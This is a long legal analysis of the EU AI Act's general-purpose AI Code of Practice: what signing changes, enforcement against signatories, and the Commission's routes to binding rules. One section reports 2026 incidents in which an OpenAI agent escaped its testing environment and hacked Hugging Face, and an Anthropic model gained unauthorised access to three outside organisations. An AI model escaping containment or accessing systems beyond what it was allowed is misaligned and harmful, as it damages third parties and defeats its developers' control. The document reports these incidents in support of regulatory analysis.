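Experience with high-risk systems suggests that a standard for models would take years. The Commission first asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In July 2026 the legislators still cited late standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in early 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would not be ready before 2030.

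The delay may be partly deliberate. Methods for evaluating advanced models change quickly, and a code is easier to revise than a standard.

### Two leftovers from the 2026 amendments

Since the repeal, an "approved" code in the third sentence of Article 53(4) can only sensibly mean one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If "approved" still referred to the repealed procedure, signatories would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, even though the first sentence lets them rely on the code. The same reading also fits Article 89(1), which lets the AI Office monitor whether providers adhere to "approved codes of practice". Some lawyers already used the word this way before the repeal. The law firm Skadden (2025) described the GPAI Code as "formally approved" on 1 August 2025, the date of the Commission's favourable opinion. This was imprecise while a separate approval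 procedure existed, but it is now close to the best reading of the Act.

The other leftover is that recital 41 mistakenly refers to Article 54(2) instead of Article 55(2). Article 55(2) itself still allows providers to rely on a code for the systemic-risk duties, though a critic might try to argue that the recital omits those duties on purpose and that reliance no longer extends to them.

### What signing changes in practice

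The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 give the clearest official account of what signatories gain. For companies that adhere to an adequate code, the Commission said it would focus on whether they keep their commitments. It also said signatories would benefit from increased trust.

Under the guidelines, other companies are expected to explain how they comply, for example through a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. A company that rejects the code may therefore still have to study it closely and justify each departure from it. A company that signs only some chapters, as xAI did, is in the same position for the duties covered by the chapters it left out.

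Signatories could also expect more help at the start. *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, published by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, reports that the AI Office promised to help providers comply, "especially Code of Practice signatories". Skadden took the guidance as an informal admission that providers might need a grace period. The Commission said that in the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That period ended when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

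Signing the code does not limit those powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. A provider that intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine even if its model complies with every other rule.

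The code's most definite legal effect is in Article 101. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account commitments made in codes of practice, as well as commitments that a provider offered during an investigation and that the Commission then made binding. This affects the size of the fine, not whether the company broke the law. The guidelines present it as an advantage for signatories, and it should be one for a company that kept its promises. But the Act does not say that commitments can only reduce a fine. A company that promised a particular safeguard and then neglected it would find it hard to claim that it did not know the safeguard was needed.

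### Four companies and a theft

Four imaginary companies each have a model that presents systemic risk. Intruders break into each company's systems and steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but a theft does not by itself prove that the protection was inadequate.

Alder has signed the GPAI Code and carried out all its security measures. Birch has signed but left out one of the access controls it had committed to. Cedar has not signed and uses its own methods. The theft from Dogwood happens some years later, when a harmonised standard on cybersecurity exists and Dogwood has followed it.

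| Company | What it would show in its defence | What the Commission must prove to fine it | Effect of the code on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | That it carried out the code's measures | That its protection was inadequate all the same, and that Alder was at least negligent | Its commitments should count in its favour |
| Birch | That its other measures made up for the missing control | That its protection was inadequate, and that Birch was at least negligent | The commitments it kept may help, but the broken one may count against it |
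| Cedar | That its own methods were adequate | That its protection was inadequate, and that Cedar was at least negligent | None |
| Dogwood | That it followed the standard | That Dogwood did not really follow the standard, or that the standard is defective or does not cover the weakness; then inadequate protection and negligence | None, unless it has also signed a code |

Alder followed an officially recognised code and Dogwood an officially recognised standard, but Dogwood is in a safer legal position. The Commission could decide that Alder's protection was inadequate because attackers had become more capable since 2025, and request improvements without finding fault with the code. To request improvements from Dogwood, it would have to show what was wrong with the standard or with how Dogwood used it.

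Birch's broken promise is a breach of the law only if the missing control left the model without adequate protection. If it did, Birch may be worse off than Cedar because, by signing the code, it showed that it knew about the control. Cedar has to explain more at the start, but it made no promise that the Commission could use as evidence against it.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Birch has a turnover of €40 billion, its maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If Cedar is a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, 3% would be only €600,000, so its maximum is €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

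Article 99 caps fines on small companies at the lower of the two limits instead of the higher, but only for fines under that article, which national authorities impose. Article 101 has no such rule, so Cedar would have to rely on the requirement that a fine be proportionate. The Commission would be unlikely to fine it anywhere near the maximum, but the fixed limit still gives a small provider a strong reason to choose the method of compliance that the Commission already knows.

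### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the full code, may be the first companies to find out how much it helps a signatory. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing.

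The Commission had begun to use its new powers by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to selected developers of the most advanced models, without naming them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts about incidents in which companies lost control of models.

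Euronews was the first to report, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the Commission was investigating the two companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

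By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

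So far, both companies have received formal requests despite signing, and the documents they volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. The incidents were serious enough to justify questions to any provider, so the requests do not show that signing is worthless. Virkkunen's explanation of the September requests suggests that regular contact with the AI Office may matter more than a signature, although signing probably makes that contact easier.

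The topics of the requests show the code's influence more clearly. The code commits signatories to external evaluation, which Article 55 does not mention. When the AI Office asks signatories about external evaluation, it is therefore asking about a promise they made. Asking a non-signatory the same question would mean using the code as a benchmark for a company that never accepted it.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of models before they are placed on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exclusion covers the two incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

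The text gives both sides some support. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which suggests that the legislators wanted to cover at least some activity before release. But the exclusion is broad, and it is hard to fine a company under Article 55 for testing a model it has never offered in the Union. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned tests outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape would not qualify. The Commission's case would be much easier if the models involved were already on the market, because the exclusion would then not apply.

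The code cannot fill this gap. Signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to sending the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights, so a hack that caused little damage might fall outside it. If the Act does not apply to an incident, a company that misses the five-day deadline has broken only its commitment under the code, and the Commission cannot fine it for that.

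If the Commission opens proceedings, it will follow an implementing regulation that has been in force since 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers access to the Commission's file and a company's right to comment in writing on preliminary findings. If the Commission decided to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have to take the company's commitments under the code into account. That decision would be the first to show whether those commitments lowered the fine or made the company's conduct look worse.

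## The binding rules the Commission can still adopt

The GPAI Code does not bind even its signatories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. To make detailed duties binding on model providers, the Commission must write its own rules, accept binding commitments from a single company, or ask the legislators to amend the AI Act. It can use most of its remaining powers only after a problem with a code, a standard or a company's handling of risk.

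### Common rules for general-purpose models

Article 56(9) comes closest to the repealed power. It lets the Commission adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, by implementing act and with a committee vote, if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the code is not adequate. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 56* keeps the 2024 wording of this paragraph.

The first situation can no longer arise, because the experts finished the GPAI Code in time, but the second still can. A finding of inadequacy in 2027 or 2030 should be enough, because the sentence begins a new condition with "or if" and Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring the codes. A company might argue instead that the date covers both situations and that the whole power expired in August 2025.

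Paragraph 9 still requires the AI Office to make this finding "following its assessment under paragraph 6", although the new paragraph 6 gives the assessment to the Commission. The mismatch has no legal effect, because the AI Office counts as the Commission throughout the Act, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*. Because of the reference to paragraph 6, the Commission must get the AI Board's opinion before it declares a code inadequate.

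Common rules would apply to all providers of general-purpose models, whether or not they had signed the code. Rules concerning Article 55 would apply only to providers whose models present systemic risk. Common rules could cover any topic that Article 56(2) lists for codes, but they could not change the scope of the Act. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk would remain exempt from the documentation duties, and the Commission could not use common rules to settle the dispute over whether the Act covers testing before a model's release.

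Article 41 expressly allows a provider to depart from common specifications by showing that its own methods work as well. Article 56(9) has no such provision for common rules, which suggests that providers would have to follow them as written. A provider could reply that Article 53(4) lets companies demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and that an implementing act cannot take this option away. The better view is probably that common rules would define the duty more precisely, and that any alternative would have to meet that definition. The Commission could avoid the argument by including a clause in the rules that allows equivalent methods.

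### Copying the code into common rules

The Commission could use Article 56(9) to make much of the GPAI Code binding, but it would first have to find the code inadequate.

The Commission would need a good reason to replace the code with binding rules. A new kind of systemic risk might appear that the Safety and Security chapter does not address. Or the Court of Justice might interpret the duty to respect copyright opt-outs more broadly than the Copyright chapter does, so that the chapter no longer covered Article 53. Evidence that signatories had followed a measure faithfully without reducing the risk would also be a good reason. A low number of signatories would not be, since a code can cover every duty in the Act and still be unpopular. If signatories broke their commitments, the Commission would have reason to investigate them, but not to replace the code.

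If the Commission found only the Safety and Security chapter inadequate in 2027, it could draft common rules on Article 55 that keep the sound parts of the chapter, such as the written framework and the review every 12 months, and add what was missing. Companies that had never signed the code would then have to follow those parts too, as they would if "general validity" made the code binding.

Some of the chapter would be harder to copy into common rules. Ebers warned in Verfassungsblog in April 2025 that the Commission would exceed its implementing powers if it approved the third draft of the code unamended, because he thought the draft went beyond the Act. His objection would also apply to common rules that repeated the draft's measures, so the Commission might have to drop or soften the requirement for external evaluation.

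A company could also accuse the Commission of misusing its powers, a ground for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty. It would have to show that the Commission's main aim was to make a satisfactory code binding and that the finding of inadequacy was a pretext. This would be hard to prove if the Commission had identified a genuine gap, but much easier if the common rules were the old code with a few words changed, especially since the legislators had removed the power to approve codes.

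So common rules can only partly replace the repealed power, under which the Commission could have approved a code because it was good and kept its text intact. To impose similar content now, the Commission must first publicly reject a code that it organised and has already endorsed. Signatories could then no longer rely on the rejected chapter, so the Commission would want the new rules ready at about the same time.

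The procedure need not take long. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the Commission opened its draft rules on enforcement procedure to public comment on 12 March 2026. Those rules were in force by 10 August, five months later. Common rules on systemic risk would be more controversial, and the Commission would also need time for the new assessment, so a year is a more realistic guess for them.

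### Common rules for marking and labelling

The new Article 50(7) gives the Commission a similar power for AI-generated content. If the Commission finds a labelling code inadequate, it may adopt common rules by implementing act, again with a committee vote. Unlike Article 56(9), Article 50(7) does not cover the case where a code is never finished, so the Commission can use this power only if a code has been completed.

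These rules would bind companies that provide AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and those that use AI to make deepfakes or certain texts on matters of public interest. The European Commission says a signatory can leave the labelling code by sending a letter from a senior executive, but companies could not opt out of common rules.

Common rules would also do more to unify practice on labelling than on models, because the Commission alone supervises model providers but shares supervision of labelling with national authorities. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, and without common rules they could reach different conclusions about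 whether a company's own labelling method is good enough.

The Commission currently has no basis for using this power, because it found the labelling code adequate in July 2026. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by the end of that month, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). There is also little evidence yet to justify reversing that assessment, because the duty to mark output in a machine-readable way has only just begun to apply across the market. Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

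### Common specifications

Common specifications, the Commission's substitute for a missing standard, are best known from the rules on high-risk AI systems, but they also apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 41* covers "the obligations set out in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V", which contain Articles 53 and 55.

Two conditions must both hold. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways:

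- no standards body accepted it;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- they did not deal sufficiently with fundamental rights;
- they did not comply with the request.

Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard on the duties in question, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period.

Before it starts drafting, the Commission must tell the committee on standards that it considers these conditions met. While drafting, it must consult the advisory forum, a body of commercial and non-commercial representatives. The forum is now in operation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November. The member states then vote on the draft in committee.

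A provider that follows all or part of the common specifications is presumed to comply with the legal duties that those parts cover. A provider that prefers its own solution must justify that it meets the duties "to a level at least equivalent thereto". This is probably a harder test than the one for companies that have not signed a code, whose methods need only be "adequate". Common specifications are therefore less binding than common rules seem to be, but they put more pressure on companies that don't follow them than a code puts on companies that don't sign it.

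They are also temporary. Once the reference to a harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the specifications that cover the same duties. A member state that thinks a specification falls short can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission must then consider whether to amend the specification.

Article 41 does not prevent the Commission from basing specifications on the GPAI Code, or require it to find the code inadequate first. Companies that already followed the code would then gain the presumption of conformity they lack today. In this respect, Article 41 suits a successful code better than Article 56(9) does.

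The obstacle is that the Commission has not requested a standard for models, so no request can have failed. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is holding back to test the code first. When preparing a request, the Commission must consult the AI Board, the advisory forum and other interested parties, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. If the standards bodies accepted the request, the Commission might then have to wait years to see whether they missed the deadline.

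The Commission seems reluctant to write technical rules such as common specifications itself, and its response to late standards for high-risk systems is some evidence of this. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it would consider issuing common specifications to replace deficient standards for these systems. The Commission instead proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. In recital 40 of the amending regulation, the legislators listed delays in both standards and common specifications among their reasons for the postponement.

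### Commitments that bind one company

The Commission can also make a single company's commitments binding. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may request that a provider take measures to comply with Article 53, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

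If a company had left out one of the code's security measures and promised to introduce it, the Commission could make the promise legally binding on that company alone. It would not need a vote by the member states or a finding about the code. The power covers only mitigation measures for systemic risks, so the Commission could not use it for the code's copyright measures or for a provider whose model presents no systemic risk.

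A provider's commitments can probably go further than common rules. In competition law, the Court of Justice has accepted that a company may offer more than the Commission could have imposed on it, and the same reasoning fits here. For example, a provider could agree to external evaluation even if a binding rule requiring it of every provider would go beyond what the Act allows.

Enforcing a commitment is less certain, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not separately mention a broken commitment. The Commission could try to show that the breach also infringes Article 55, or it could formally request the promised measure and fine the provider if it still refused.

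In 2026, legislators gave the AI Office a parallel power over the AI systems it supervises, and they drafted it more carefully than Article 93. The AI Office could use this power to make parts of the labelling code binding on a company that runs a chatbot on its own model. Under the new Article 75b, it can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Article 75c provides for fines and for daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income. The legislators did not add the same provisions to Article 93.

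The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to the first use of Article 93(3). A settlement would give the Commission specific safeguards without first having to establish that the Act applies to testing before release, and the companies would avoid a finding that they broke the law. By early December 2026, however, nobody had announced a structured dialogue or an offer of commitments.

### Delegated acts

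Four provisions in the chapter on general-purpose models let the Commission adopt delegated acts.

- Article 51(3) covers the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators for deciding which models present systemic risk.
- Article 52(4) covers the criteria in Annex XIII for designating such models individually.
- Article 53(5) covers methods for measuring and calculating some of the information in the technical documentation, such as computing power and energy use.
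- Article 53(6) covers the minimum contents of the documentation, which are in Annexes XI and XII.

The first two affect who has to comply. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would not need new legislation to adopt the higher computing threshold that France proposed, and Article 55 would then no longer apply to some providers.

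The last two could bring some of the code's Transparency chapter into law. The Commission could add to the annexes any items that appear only in the Model Documentation Form. It would have to justify the change by "evolving technological developments", but it would not have to find the code inadequate first. All providers subject to the documentation duties, including those that never signed the code, would then have to record the information.

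Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. None of these powers covers the copyright policy or the measures for managing systemic risk, so they do not apply to most of the code.

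The Commission has already set details that all providers must follow for one duty, without a delegated or implementing act. Article 53(1)(d) requires the public summary of training content to follow "a template provided by the AI Office". The template came out on 24 July 2025, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. A provider that rejects the code must still use the template, because the Act itself requires it.

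### Amending the Act

Parliament and the Council could make the whole code binding by amending the Act. They could add the code's measures to Article 55 or a new annex, give the code a presumption of conformity, or restore the approval power and define its effect. The limits on implementing and delegated acts would not bind them as legislators. The Commission regularly assesses whether the Act needs changes and describes the legislative procedure as the general way to make them (European Commission, 2025), but it can only propose amendments.

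The 2026 amending regulation was quick, taking just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. An amendment imposing new duties on model providers would probably take longer because it would reopen the arguments of 2023.

The same regulation shows how legislators tend to handle technical detail. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it. Examples, including refusal training and content filters, are in a recital, which is not binding. Legislators who wanted to strengthen the rules on models would therefore more likely add a short duty to Article 55, such as one on external evaluation, than copy 40 measures from the code.

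### The routes compared

| Route | What opens it | Who decides | Whom it binds | Effect | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules, Article 56(9) | A finding that the code for models is inadequate | Commission, with a committee vote | All providers of the models concerned | Binding detail on Articles 53 and 55 | None |
| Common rules, Article 50(7) | A finding that a labelling code is inadequate | Commission, with a committee vote | Providers and users of the AI systems concerned | Binding detail on marking and labelling | None |
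| Common specifications, Article 41 | A failed request for a standard, with none expected soon | Commission, with a committee vote | All providers concerned, unless they justify an equivalent solution | Presumption of conformity | None for models |
| Commitments, Article 93(3) | An offer during a structured dialogue | Commission | One provider | Binding measures against a systemic risk | None known |
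| Delegated acts | Mainly technological change | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | All providers concerned | New thresholds, criteria or documentation requirements | None known for models |
| Amendment of the Act | A Commission proposal | Parliament and the Council | Anyone the new text covers | Any change the Treaties allow | July 2026, but without changing Articles 53 and 55 |

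Article 56(9) could put the content of today's code into law more directly than any other power the Commission can use without new legislation. It covers the duties in both Articles 53 and 55, applies to the whole market, and depends on a finding that the Commission makes itself. A delegated act would be simpler for the documentation form alone. But only an amendment could oblige every provider to follow the whole code while the Commission still considers it adequate.

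The Commission has not announced plans to use any of these routes to replace the GPAI Code. Its October 2026 advice on Commitment 8 suggests that, for now, it would rather explain the voluntary text than write a binding one.

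## What is gained and lost by making a voluntary code binding

A voluntary code lets each company decide whether the detailed rules apply to it. Making the code binding would apply them even to companies that refused to sign. It would also change how companies negotiate the text, how quickly anyone can revise it, and who is responsible for its content. The two codes under the AI Act and an older EU code on disinformation provide some evidence on these points, although none of the three has become compulsory.

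### Who signed the GPAI Code and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 organisations as signatories of the whole GPAI Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and LINAGORA. xAI is still listed for the Safety and Security chapter only. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

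An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight of them are no longer on it, and one new signatory, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The eight were little-known organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and none of the large developers has left. The Commission did not give a reason on the list for the eight departures. Those organisations may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have concluded that they did not provide general-purpose models.

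Meta opposed the code before the text was final. In February 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). The experts then published two more versions, but on 18 July, eight days after the final text appeared, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign. Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that he cited legal uncertainties and measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

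xAI objected to only part of the code. It said that it supported AI safety and would therefore sign that chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. The statement is in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

| Company | GPAI Code, September 2026 | Labelling code, November 2026 |
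|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed as providers |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Not listed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed as a provider |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not listed | Not listed |

Most of the best-known Western developers support the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is the main exception. Making the chapter binding would add few companies to those that already follow it, but they would be the ones that have shown the least interest in following it.

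### Equal rules for competitors

The main argument for making the code binding is that a voluntary code puts signatories at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two companies finish similar models in the same week. One has signed the code and spends six weeks on an external evaluation. The other has not signed, relies on its own staff and releases its model immediately. The second company gains six weeks of sales, and the first company's managers will doubt that signing was worthwhile.

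The signatories discussed marginal-risk clauses with the AI Office in July 2026, which suggests that they take this competitive pressure seriously. Such clauses would be harder to justify if every company selling in the Union had to follow the same measures, although competitors elsewhere could still create the same pressure.

A defender of the voluntary code can answer that the second company still owes the same duties under Article 55. It has to show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more questions from the AI Office. If six weeks of external evaluation were necessary for that model, releasing it without that evaluation would break the law, whether or not the company had signed the code.

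That answer is correct, but it requires the Commission to prove its case against each company separately. "Adequate" is vague enough that a company with good lawyers can defend a wide range of methods. Under a binding rule, instead of arguing about adequacy, an inspector would quickly check whether an outside evaluation took place.

However, a binding code would more reliably equalise providers' procedures than the safety of their models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance. Companies decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions they made. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

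Her criticism applies to signatories too, since each sets its own risk tiers under the code. If the Commission copied that part of the code into common rules, Meta would have to write a framework but could still choose a higher level of acceptable risk than Anthropic. To prevent that, the Commission would have to set the level itself, which the experts who wrote the code did not attempt.

### Signatories that leave

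A company can also sign a voluntary code and later withdraw. No major developer has done so under the AI Act, but it has happened with the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were the first to sign that code, in 2018. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments on matters such as political advertising, fake accounts, fact-checking and researchers' access to data. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, and the company withdrew from the code in May 2023.

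The withdrawal ended Twitter's commitments but not its legal duties. From August 2023 the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December, partly over its measures against information manipulation. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data, not for spreading disinformation.

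Supporters of voluntary codes can point out that the Commission eventually enforced the law against a company that had left the code. Critics can reply that the Commission took two years to reach its first decision, which did not address the code's central subject. Both are right, but the delay matters more for AI models, because a company can release several generations of a model in two years.

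### The disinformation code under the Digital Services Act

In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national digital regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The change took effect on 1 July 2025. The code remained voluntary, and X did not have to rejoin.

The new status nevertheless gave the code more weight. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, which now covers the commitments they made under the code. The Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has reduced its risks properly. Under a recital of the Digital Services Act, it can also take into account that a platform refused to take part in a code without properly explaining why.

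Annual outside audits of AI companies would close part of the gap between a voluntary code and a binding one. An auditor would check whether OpenAI or Google had kept its promises, and the public would not have to rely so heavily on the companies' own reports. The AI Act does not require such audits of model providers, so the legislators would have to add them.

The conversion also had a drawback. In January 2025, before the new status took effect, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from all of the code's fact-checking commitments. It argued that this kind of fact-checking did not suit its services. Google had not carried out those commitments, so its withdrawal took little away from users. But the timing suggests that a company may make an ambitious promise while it has little legal effect and drop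 it when auditors are about to check compliance.

Supporters of binding rules could draw the opposite lesson from this episode. A promise that a company keeps only while nobody enforces it is not worth much, and Google could not have withdrawn from a legal duty. A shorter list of commitments that companies carry out may also protect people better than a longer one that they ignore.

### The uptake of the labelling code

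The labelling code attracted far more signatures than the GPAI Code. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November. Of the 266, 103 signed the section for providers of generative AI systems and 219 signed the section for deployers, which use such systems to make deepfakes or certain texts, so 56 signed both. The deployers include Lufthansa, the fashion house Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania.

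Perhaps only a few dozen companies provide general-purpose models in Europe, so 21 full signatories could be a large share. Many thousands of organisations publish AI-generated images or text, and 266 is a very small share of those. The labelling code may therefore be the less successful of the two in coverage, and common rules for labelling would affect many more organisations.

Meta signed the labelling code a year after it refused the GPAI Code. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, points out that a company can consistently do both, because the GPAI Code covers models and the labelling code covers the content that AI systems produce. The labelling code's commitments were also closer to what Meta already did. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, traces Meta's approach to labelling back to February 2024 and mentions its work with other companies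 on technical methods.

When Meta signed the code, it warned that a growing array of labels would overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. Google had announced its own signature four days earlier. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) presented the decision as a continuation of the company's work on watermarks but, according to PPC Land, also warned that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's aim of simplification. Both companies signed despite reservations about the text, perhaps because refusing would have been less convenient.

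Companies that don't sign the labelling code may have to convince several national authorities that their own methods work. The Commission promotes the code as a predictable way to comply, whichever authority is responsible. This predictability probably helps smaller firms that build on other companies' models the most. About half of the signatories by July were small, young companies. It matters less to Meta, because the AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model.

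### How quickly each kind of rule can change

Speed is the usual reason for preferring codes to legislation. *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), a study by two lawyers for the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the Act's reliance on a code to the pace of AI development, which strains traditional regulation. The labelling code contains details that could become outdated. For example, PPC Land reports that the code requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), while stating that watermarks may be less reliable in shorter passages. The drafters also dropped one alternative to watermarking that appeared in an earlier draft.

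But the record so far does not show that codes are much faster to write than binding rules. The GPAI Code and the labelling code each took about nine months. The 2026 amending regulation, a full legislative act, took just over eight months, and the Commission's less controversial rules on enforcement procedure took only five.

A voluntary code is not obviously faster to revise than an implementing act either. In September 2026, 14 months after publication, the Commission was still offering the original GPAI Code for signature. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, welcomed the code in the summer of 2025 in its comment *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It already wanted later versions to give more detail on external evaluations, how to identify systemic risks and which documents companies should publish. Each signatory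 can also decline an update, whereas an amended implementing act would apply to every provider on the same day.

The AI Office can interpret a voluntary code more quickly than a binding one, as its advice on marginal-risk clauses showed, and nobody is likely to challenge such advice in court. If the code were binding, the Office could still issue guidance, but a company facing a fine would have more reason to contest it, and a substantive change to the text would need a new vote by the member states.

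Binding and voluntary rules therefore suit different parts of a code. A deadline for reporting an incident or a yearly review of a risk framework will probably make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, so the Commission would lose little by making it binding. Technical methods, such as a way of watermarking text or measuring a dangerous capability, are better left in a document that experts can revise and companies can depart from.

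### Room for other methods

A voluntary code lets a company use its own method if that is safer or cheaper than the one in the code. This matters most for companies whose business differs from that of the typical signatory. For example, measures to prevent the theft of a model's weights serve no purpose once the company has published the weights. Kaplan's complaint about open-source models is at least plausible for such rules, but it is not a reason for a company to object to assessing a model's risks before publishing it.

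A provider that does not sign has to explain its methods to the Commission but not to the public. Nobody outside the AI Office can therefore judge yet how well this freedom works, including whether Meta has found a good alternative to the Safety and Security chapter or just one that costs less.

Binding rules could preserve some freedom in how providers comply by permitting equivalent methods. The Commission could also wait to make a measure compulsory until signatories had tested it for some years and no good alternative had appeared. Doing so would then prevent few experiments. In August 2025, when the GPAI Code was three weeks old, nobody could have known which of its measures met those conditions.

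A voluntary code can also cover organisations that have no corresponding legal duty. According to the European Commission, a provider without a systemic-risk model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter and specify which of its models will follow it. Companies that sell watermarking tools can sign the labelling code, although only providers of AI systems have a legal duty to mark content. An implementing act could not impose duties on these companies that the Act does not.

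The code may also be useful outside the Union without being binding. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the code would be valuable for global governance at a time when many countries were moving away from hard regulation of AI. Developers can adopt its measures worldwide, and foreign governments can borrow them, whether or not they are binding in Europe. Binding force might give the measures more prestige, but it would also tie them to a law that some governments and companies dislike.

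### Experts without a mandate

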